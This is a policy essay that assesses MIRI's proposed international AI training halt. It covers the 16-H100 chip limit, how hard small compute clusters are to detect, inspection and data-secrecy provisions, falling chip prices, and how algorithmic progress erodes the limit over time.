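A university group that tests the claims of AI companies may not want its computers in a building run by one of them. Either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse permission for training above 10^22 FLOP, and Article IV does not require them to give a reason. A laboratory in a third country would need permission from two foreign governments for such training.

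Scher and colleagues reply that research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted, and that small training runs would need no approval. The exempt chips protect a small group's independence better than either promise, because the group could use them without running its work in someone else's building. This is a good argument against setting the limit as low as one or two chips.

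Hospitals, banks and start-ups also have data they may not be allowed to show outsiders. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body's staff could examine all the training data, and could reject the project if the owner refused. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for these inspections to be supervised, held at the owner's site if necessary, and logged to show what inspectors looked at. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The draft lists health records, trade secrets and bank data as material to protect.

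Smaller jobs would need no such review, but monitoring could still expose data if inspectors reran a job to check what its owner had declared. Scher and colleagues sensibly want monitoring methods to be secure and as narrow as possible, but the technology for this is immature.

Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the American and Chinese governments, unfiltered, everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance. Even if a Brazilian start-up stopped inspectors from copying its code, both governments could still read the inspectors' reports about it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by having the body share only declarations and conclusions and leave the underlying data at the owner's site. The two governments might resist, since they want to check the conclusions themselves.

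### Cheaper chips under a fixed limit

The number of people a limit affects would not stay the same. MIRI's limit is a fixed amount of computing speed and memory, and both tend to get cheaper. If the price of speed went on falling by 30 percent a year, the cost of 16 H100-equivalents would fall as follows:

price = $500,000 × 0.7^(years since 2025)

| Year | Price of 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
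| 2025 | $500,000 |
| 2027 | $245,000 |
| 2030 | $84,000 |
| 2035 | $14,000 |
| 2040 | $2,400 |

This price projection is only an extrapolation, and the agreement itself would slow the decline by restricting research into more efficient AI chips. But a halt could last for decades. If prices fell even half as fast as projected, 16 H100-equivalents would cost less than $100,000 by the mid-2030s, and it would be much harder to argue that very few individuals could own that much.

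A café that replaced the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card of 2022, in 40 computers with its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, would go from exempt to covered, even if it had the same number of customers and ran the same games.

By 2040, many more people could afford to exceed the limit, even if nobody had found a better way to train AI. If a dangerous model still took 10^24 FLOP to train, as MIRI's ban assumes it does today, 16 H100-equivalents would still need two years to train it, so regulators would have no safety reason to raise the limit.

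Limits set in money are easier to correct than limits on chips. One critic of AI regulation complained that American financial surveillance rules have used a $10,000 threshold since 1970, although inflation alone should have raised it to about $80,000. A legislature could raise that threshold, and the rule would still cover the same kind of transaction. If it raised a chip limit to keep pace with the market, every exempt owner could finish a banned training run sooner.

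Hobbyists would normally be able to afford powerful chips by buying them second-hand. Another critic described building a home computer in 2016 from old server parts because they cost much less than new parts of the same power. MIRI's rules on transfer and disposal would keep many retired data-centre chips off the second-hand market. This would make hidden clusters harder to build, but it would also hurt the hobbyists whom the drafters want to spare.

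Under Plan A, governments might cap and tax production of consumer hardware, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Astral Codex Ten expects that to happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. An agreement like MIRI's could then leave redesigned gaming PCs out of the count. The critic with the old server parts found the redesign especially frightening because the manufacturer would decide what people could do with their own computers. Without it, a government that kept the limit at 16 would have to monitor more small businesses, and eventually more homes, as ordinary machines improved.

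## Whether holdings this small can be found

Enforcing a limit of 16 chips requires finding larger sets that their owners do not declare. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect enforcing their own limit of 16 to be "challenging".

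Each government has to find the clusters on its own territory, including those whose owners have overlooked or ignored the rule. Other governments then need evidence that it has not missed any, or kept some back for a secret project of its own. Getting this evidence matters most between the United States and China. It is also much harder, because a government can use subpoenas, company records and police at home but not in a rival's territory.

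### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate 11 search methods at different cluster sizes, first for a government searching at home and then for other governments checking the result. They rate each method as very useful, somewhat useful but unreliable, or no help. The table gives the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which they rate a method very useful.

| Method | Searching at home | Checking another country |
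|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting by owners | 16 and above | 16 and above |
| Sales and supply records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity data | None | 10,000 and above |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | 16 to 100 | None |
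| Watching the black market | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Police posing as buyers or sellers | 16 to 100 | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | 16 and above |
| Location tracking through chip software | None | None |

Large sites can be found with satellites and electricity data because they are big buildings that have their own substations and give off a lot of heat. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines it needs are visible even in public satellite images.

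Small clusters have none of these features, so authorities have to look for the owner instead of the building. Scher and colleagues rate four methods very useful for a domestic search at 16 chips: reporting, payment, undercover police and black-market monitoring. The first two depend on owners coming forward, and the other two mostly reach people who are trading chips. An owner who bought 20 chips legally in 2024 and ignored the rule would probably be found only through sales records, interviews, inspections or a whistleblower, all of which Scher and colleagues rate as unreliable at that size.

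Their confidence in sales records is also hard to follow. For holdings of 16 chips, they rate them as more useful to foreign governments than to domestic ones, although domestic authorities would have the complete records and foreign inspectors might see only samples. They may be thinking of secret state projects, which would probably have bought chips through traceable channels at some point. That is a good reason to expect the records to reveal a project with 50,000 chips, but it is weak support for expecting them to reveal a cluster of 20.

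The records also have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* on chip ownership that it has no definitive breakdown of owners outside the large companies it lists, and these other owners presumably include most of the small ones. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many other specialised components, whose suppliers could also help reveal an undeclared site.

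Whistleblowers could help find holdings of any size. Article X of MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, void contracts meant to silence them, and offer them and their families asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human intelligence, which includes whistleblowers, spies and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Nuclear inspectors already rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). But a tip requires someone who knows about the site and is willing to talk, and perhaps only two or three people would know about a pair of servers, compared with the hundreds who may work on a large data centre.

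### The timetable and Article V

Scher and colleagues propose that authorities begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters, with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, could take until the end of the second year. The proposal assumes that governments would already have been tracking the clusters above 10,000 before the agreement took effect. By day 10, international inspectors would also be investigating every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

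The deadlines closely match the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the level at which MIRI's draft bans training:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A cluster slightly larger than one of these sizes would come under monitoring just before it could finish a banned run. A slightly smaller one would fall under the next deadline, which is much later. For example, 99 chips would need 118 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but authorities would have two years to find them, long enough for the owner to finish six banned runs.

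The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which allows only 120 days for every covered cluster. A government that followed the timetable would be in breach from day 121 until it found its last small cluster, which could be 20 months later. Scher and colleagues expect owners to have reported every covered cluster by day 100. They may therefore have meant the 120 days for declared clusters and the two years for finding the rest, but Article V does not make that distinction. Negotiators could fix this by writing the staged deadlines into the article.

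### Where most of the chips are

Starting with the largest sites makes sense if they hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues conclude that they do, and that authorities would register most chips quickly even though most clusters would take much longer to find. They base this on the Pareto distribution that they fitted to data on AI supercomputers, in which a higher exponent *a* makes large clusters rarer. If *M* is the size of the largest cluster and *a* is not exactly 1, the share of chips in clusters above size *x* is:

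share = (M^(1−a) − x^(1−a)) ÷ (M^(1−a) − 16^(1−a))

Suppose the largest cluster has 100,000 chips and *a* is 0.5. The share of chips in clusters above 1,000 is then:

(316 − 32) ÷ (316 − 4) ≈ 91 percent

The table compares this case with *a* = 1, which needs a slightly different formula. Both values are only illustrations.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered clusters with 100 chips or fewer | 61% | 84% |
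| Share of chips in those small clusters | 2% | 21% |
| Share of chips in clusters above 1,000 | 91% | 53% |
| Share of chips in clusters above 10,000 | 69% | 26% |

Small clusters outnumber large ones in both cases, but the share of chips they hold differs tenfold, so the exponent matters a great deal. The data, which come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), are weakest for small clusters. The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Its compilers consider the overall distribution broadly representative, but they relied on uneven public reporting, which rarely covers clusters as small as 30 chips.

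Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s. Inspectors could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a few companies that already keep careful records.

But the chips that inspectors miss could still be enough for a banned run. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. In November 2025 MIRI published a reply to the objection that countries would cheat. Its author guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and hoped that this would be too few to matter. Even 10,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours if gathered in one data centre. The author expected the number of unmonitored chips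 to fall as they wore out, but knew of no good estimate of how long that takes.

### Where detection breaks down

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten published the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how small a facility can be and still be found. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible for small clusters, though at greater cost. They expect the third to fail first as clusters get smaller, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately concealing the site. That is about 600 times MIRI's limit.

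They reached this figure by examining each method at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out in satellite images because it needs large cooling towers or chillers to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, it is of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It detected every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

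**Aircraft.** Drones and planes take sharper pictures, but these still show only the outside of a building. They also need access to the country's airspace, which a government hiding chips could refuse.

**Electricity records.** A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. At 10 megawatts it stands out to the utility, but the load alone does not distinguish it from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. At one megawatt, its load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. At 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, it is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone. Sixteen H100s would draw about a sixth of that.

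**Records and human sources.** Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Small facilities are harder to trace because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

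**Signals and ground sensors.** Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the size below which these methods fail to detect a holding. Ground sensors, which pick up vibration and noise, have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

Public knowledge of large sites has improved since then. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a possible range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits, news reports and company statements. This coverage is impressive for an organisation that cannot compel answers, but it does little to lower the minimum size at which sites can be detected. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing. It also notes that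 Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside, so even some large sites may be hard to identify by satellite.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis of public research. It is good evidence that searchers can find a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but weaker evidence that they cannot find one with 3,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively concealing a facility could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They did not study how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and they left out gaming cards.

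The figure will also rise as chips become more efficient, because satellites and electricity records detect heat and power, not computing speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. Over five years that comes to:

1.6^5 ≈ 10.5

A 10-megawatt site built with 2031 chips could therefore hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents and look the same as one that holds 10,000 today. MIRI's draft would slow this trend by restricting research into better chips, but it would not undo progress made before it took effect.

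### Clusters between 100 and 10,000 chips

The two assessments are closer than the figures of 16 and 10,000 suggest. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they expect that finding smaller ones would require domestic authorities. They are more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about what those authorities could achieve with reporting duties and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten grant that such records can lead to a chip's owner, but not necessarily to the building it is in.

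The most worrying clusters have 100 to 10,000 chips, well above MIRI's limit. They could complete a banned training run within four months and are small enough to escape detection by satellite. An owner with 17 chips would need almost two years for such a run, which gives investigators time. One with 1,000 chips would need 12 days, and neither assessment gives much reason to expect outsiders to find the site.

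A secret project spread over many small sites would be easier to find than any one of the sites. MIRI estimated in April 2026 that a large project of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If each site had an independent chance *p* of discovery in a year, the chance that all *n* sites would escape is:

(1 − p)^n

If the chance of finding any one site is only 0.1 percent, a single site would almost certainly escape detection, but 1,000 sites would have a 37 percent chance of all escaping, and 10,000 sites almost none. Missing some sets of 20 chips is therefore less of a concern. However, this reasoning assumes that one discovery would expose the whole project, and MIRI acknowledges that the operator of one small site could deny doing anything prohibited. It also doesn't apply to 1,000 chips in one building, because investigators then have only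 one site to find.

### A law that inspectors cannot fully check

MIRI noted in the same post that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", but a legal limit may still be useful. Compulsory reporting requires one, and it is the only method that Scher and colleagues rate very useful at every size from 16 chips up, both at home and abroad. Most universities, hospitals and companies would probably obey the limit, since they have little to gain from an illegal cluster and a lot to lose.

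A low limit would also make prosecution simpler. If the law banned unregistered holdings, prosecutors would only have to count the chips, rather than prove what they had been doing, as a ban on only large training runs would require. Police who found 300 undeclared chips could act at once, whatever the owner claimed to be using them for. Whistleblowers would know what to report, and investigators who found an order for 40 chips in a dealer's records would have a reason to ask where the chips had gone.

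Harack and colleagues give another reason to cover small sites. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, rules that covered only large data centres would miss much of what they were meant to control.

But these advantages depend on a government that wants to enforce the law, and a state with a secret project would not enforce it against itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that domestic searches may not be enough if a country deliberately undermines its own searches. They also warn that the framework could collapse if the United States and China suspected each other of hiding chips. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that states may be unable to reach agreements they would all prefer if they cannot verify compliance.

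Challenge inspections would help only a little. Article X allows at most 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the limit. If a country had 1,000 buildings that might contain an undeclared cluster, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. MIRI's April post mentions random inspections, but Article X provides only for inspections based on credible information and approved by both council members. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, so they could follow up a good tip quickly, but they could not search for small clusters without one.

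A strict limit could increase distrust. Under Article V, a forgotten set of 20 chips in a university basement would put a country in breach, just as a secret military project would. Small breaches like this would be common in the first years, and rivals would have to decide which were innocent.

A limit of 16 therefore makes more sense as domestic law than as a test of whether a country is complying. Negotiators could keep the limit for owners but, for clusters below some larger size, judge governments by their efforts, such as whether they audit sales records and follow up tips. Article V already requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and catch new clusters. The United States and China would still have to rely on their intelligence services for some assurance about clusters of 100 to 10,000 chips, and the available evidence does not show how well those services can find them.

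### The 1963 test ban

Scher and colleagues argue for bringing clusters under the rules in stages, starting with the largest, and cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for fitting rules to what states can detect. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a poor precedent for a fixed limit of 16 chips. Its negotiators left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect, whereas Article V forbids clusters that inspectors may never find. An agreement on the 1963 model would start at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and cover smaller clusters as detection improved. The nuclear rules expanded in this way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, though that treaty took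 effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

Whether AI negotiators could follow this example depends on how much training they want to prevent. Because 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's training ban in little more than a day, leaving clusters of that size unmonitored would defeat the ban's purpose. The same chips would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal ban training. Drafters who accept this higher threshold could set the limit on unmonitored holdings near the size that satellites can detect and still have time to catch a violator.

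## How algorithmic progress lowers the safe size

The calculation that gives 16 chips assumes the training methods of 2025. Researchers keep finding better methods and better data, so an owner who never buys another chip can still train a stronger model each year. The argument for lowering the limit over time has three steps:

1. Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given capability.
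2. An owner with a fixed number of chips can therefore train a more capable model each year in the same time.
3. A limit meant to hold unmonitored owners below a fixed capability must therefore fall each year by the same factor.

MIRI applies this argument to its own limit. Scher and colleagues write that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year, so inspectors must monitor smaller clusters over time. If the trend continued, they expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and watching data centres would no longer be enough.

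### The limit after one, two and three years

Starting from 16 H100s, the formula is:

safe number of chips = 16 ÷ (yearly gain)^years

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Falls below one H100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (assumed) | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.5 years |

After three years at threefold, a desktop computer with two RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed the limit.

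Negotiators could instead leave the limit at 16 and accept that owners will train stronger models. After three years at threefold, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as this much computation produces today:

10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Algorithmic progress also shrinks the time margin. Sixteen H100s now need two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. After one year of progress, they could train an equally capable model in eight months. That would fall to 81 days after two years and 27 days after three years.

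MIRI's draft first appeared in September 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after 15 months about four chips can do the work that took 16 when the draft came out. At sixfold a year, fewer than two are enough. The 16-chip limit may still be safe, because Scher and colleagues set the training ban low partly to leave room for better methods, but that room shrinks as methods improve and the limit stays the same.

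### Measuring the rate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. It draws on more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. The computation needed to reach a given score halved every eight to nine months, a 2.5- to 2.8-fold reduction each year, which MIRI rounds up to threefold. The data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Skill at predicting text is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

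Ho also led the best-known newer estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability, *C*, to the computation used to train it, *F*:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, using three generations of its Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was:

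e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to *k*, which is based on only 12 Llama models. The yearly gain is fivefold for the first generation, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for the third. Ho and colleagues put the full range at one- to fiftyfold. The chip limit would never have to fall if the gain were onefold, but it would drop below one H100 within nine months if the gain were fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

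The December 2025 forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher figure. One commenter objected that the result came mainly from models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have made up for poor methods with a huge amount of computation. Later developers can match such models with much less computation by avoiding that waste. The objection is a good one for chip limits, because MIRI set its training ban by looking at DeepSeek-V3, an efficient model that leaves later developers less waste to remove.

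The newest evidence comes from Anthropic. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of its Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new records with less than a fifth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure supports the first step of the argument but does not give a yearly rate, since the runs belong to different companies and the largest ones may have been wasteful.

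In June 2026, Anthropic also lowered the threshold at which it recommends that rules for large developers start, from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). About two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would require a tenfold cut.

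### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat a better method as equally useful to everyone, but some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. In the example, this design might save about 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

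Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how common such effects are. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model, singly and together, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Removing all of them raised the computation needed by less than tenfold. After adding estimates from other research for improvements they could not test, they put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 76-fold. Ho's group had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

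Most of the gap disappears at larger scale. The biggest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The 76-fold gain at small scale is equivalent to only 1.5-fold a year.

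Small developers have benefited far less from better methods than large ones, according to this research, but "small" here means runs of around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 completes in seconds. Sixteen H100s reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in nine and a half days. An owner at MIRI's limit is therefore already a large developer by this standard, and 2.1-fold a year is a better guide than 1.5-fold. At that rate, the safe size would fall from 16 chips to below one after 3.7 years.

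Methods discovered since 2023 may work less well in smaller runs, because companies tune them for runs of 10^25 FLOP and more, but a run ten times smaller would probably keep much of the benefit. If the gain in Davidson's hypothetical example rose steadily with each tenfold increase in computation, the fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP would be about threefold at 10^24.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A trend measured against the methods of 2012 could therefore continue for years without anyone improving on the methods of 2025. Negotiators should measure progress from the methods in use when they set the limit.

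The published rates leave out other gains that favour small owners. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, because they wanted to study the training run alone. A secret developer with 16 chips would have good reason to use distillation, since strong open models are free to download.

Post-training has also become more productive. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. These figures do not show how much computation the post-training took. If it took little, the owner of a few chips could make similar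 gains on a downloaded model.

### Progress during a halt

The published rates of algorithmic progress cover a period when companies bought more chips every year. An agreement would end that growth, and progress would probably slow.

If limits on computing stopped training runs from growing, methods that work better at larger scale would stop yielding larger gains. The computing used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues think this growth, more than new ideas, may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress. They expect limits on computing to slow that progress substantially.

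Davidson argues that the correction is probably small, because AI companies likely measure progress every few months and training runs grow little in that time. In another invented example, a company measures progress after a year, having trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. At the old scale of 10^25, the new methods match what the old ones would have achieved with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The lower figure applies to a halt, since training runs would no longer grow. Even at that rate, a safe size of 16 chips would fall below one chip in about three years.

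The second reason is that researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

Suppose AI tools made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, but a halt left them with a thousandth of the computation. Progress would then run at this fraction of its former speed:

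10^0.55 × 0.001^0.45 ≈ 0.16

If algorithmic progress slowed to 0.16 of its old speed, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.2-fold and a sixfold gain about 1.3-fold. The safe size would then take 10 to 16 years to fall from 16 chips to below one. These figures are rough, because nobody has tested the formula under conditions this extreme. They suggest that a halt could make a fixed limit last several times longer, even if some research continued in secret.

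Small owners could also improve without any new research, by learning what the leading companies already know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. If such methods leaked after an agreement took effect, owners of exempt chips could make years of progress in a few weeks.

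Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, would require companies to publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argued that Anthropic's figures undermine this reasoning because unmonitored computing could become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumes. Another commenter concluded that the pause could not last as long.

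A third participant, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. He pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not necessarily the strongest, and that the risk depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods would cut this to 10^26. On those guesses, 16 H100s would still need about 200 years to train a similar model. This is a fair answer for MIRI's 16 chips, but much less so for the larger clusters that inspectors might miss, because by the same estimate 10,000 H100s could train such a model in about four months.

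### A sudden jump

Algorithmic progress is also less steady than average rates suggest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size would lower a safe limit of 16 chips to 2.2.

The size of the transformer's effect is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a range of 3- to 46-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. After a 46-fold jump, about a third of an H100, or one RTX 4090, could do what previously took 16 H100s. The shift to reasoning models may have been another such jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models cost more to run.

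Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. They worry about better post-training and about a method that makes much better use of the computation used to run a model (inference). Owners of exempt chips can already do a lot of post-training and inference.

A small laboratory could have recognised the transformer, the most important advance of the past decade, if someone there had thought of it. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over the LSTM was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which anyone can train on a single chip. Other advances may be harder to recognise with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method which helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse, so researchers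 without large clusters might try it and discard it.

Developers might also abandon deep learning, the approach behind current AI. Scher and colleagues think other approaches would probably need far less computation, and they admit that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. No reduction in the chip limit would fix this, because a few ordinary computers might be enough for such an approach.

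### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better methods. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish expects that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of this work, even if training runs grow little.

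Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress squares the yearly gain, so a threefold gain becomes ninefold and a sixfold gain becomes 36-fold. The safe size would then fall from 16 chips to less than one in 15 months at the ninefold rate or nine months at the 36-fold rate, half the time it would take at the original speed.

It is hard to tell how much of this acceleration has already happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Research done by AI agents cannot account for that change, because the agents were still poor at research in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

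The main evidence for the past year is METR's study of Anthropic. Tadepalli reports that METR estimated that research there had accelerated and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments, and that the extra computing power contributed much of the gain. If so, regulators could slow AI-driven research by limiting the chips available for experiments.

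A more sceptical reading comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of comments that its pseudonymous author was still adding to in November 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but each company sped up only once. The author suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. On this view, the recent speed-up was a single step and gives no reason to expect another.

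METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital.

Automated AI researchers would help an owner at MIRI's 16-chip limit less than they help a large company, because the same 16 chips would have to run both the researchers and their experiments. A group with several thousand hidden chips could do both at once, which is one more reason to worry about clusters of that size.

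### How long small hardware trails the frontier

Small clusters can run near-frontier models much sooner than they can train them, because many open models that trail the frontier by only months fit on exempt chips. Small models have also improved quickly. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap, small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, scored slightly higher than the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

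The lag in training is years long. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, and 21 months later DeepSeek trained the stronger DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10^24, which implies a gain of at least twofold a year. If the trend of threefold gains a year has held since GPT-4's release, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 would take about 1.6 × 10^23 now, and 16 H100s could train it in four months. This is a projection, and the chips' owner would also need the data and skill of a leading company.

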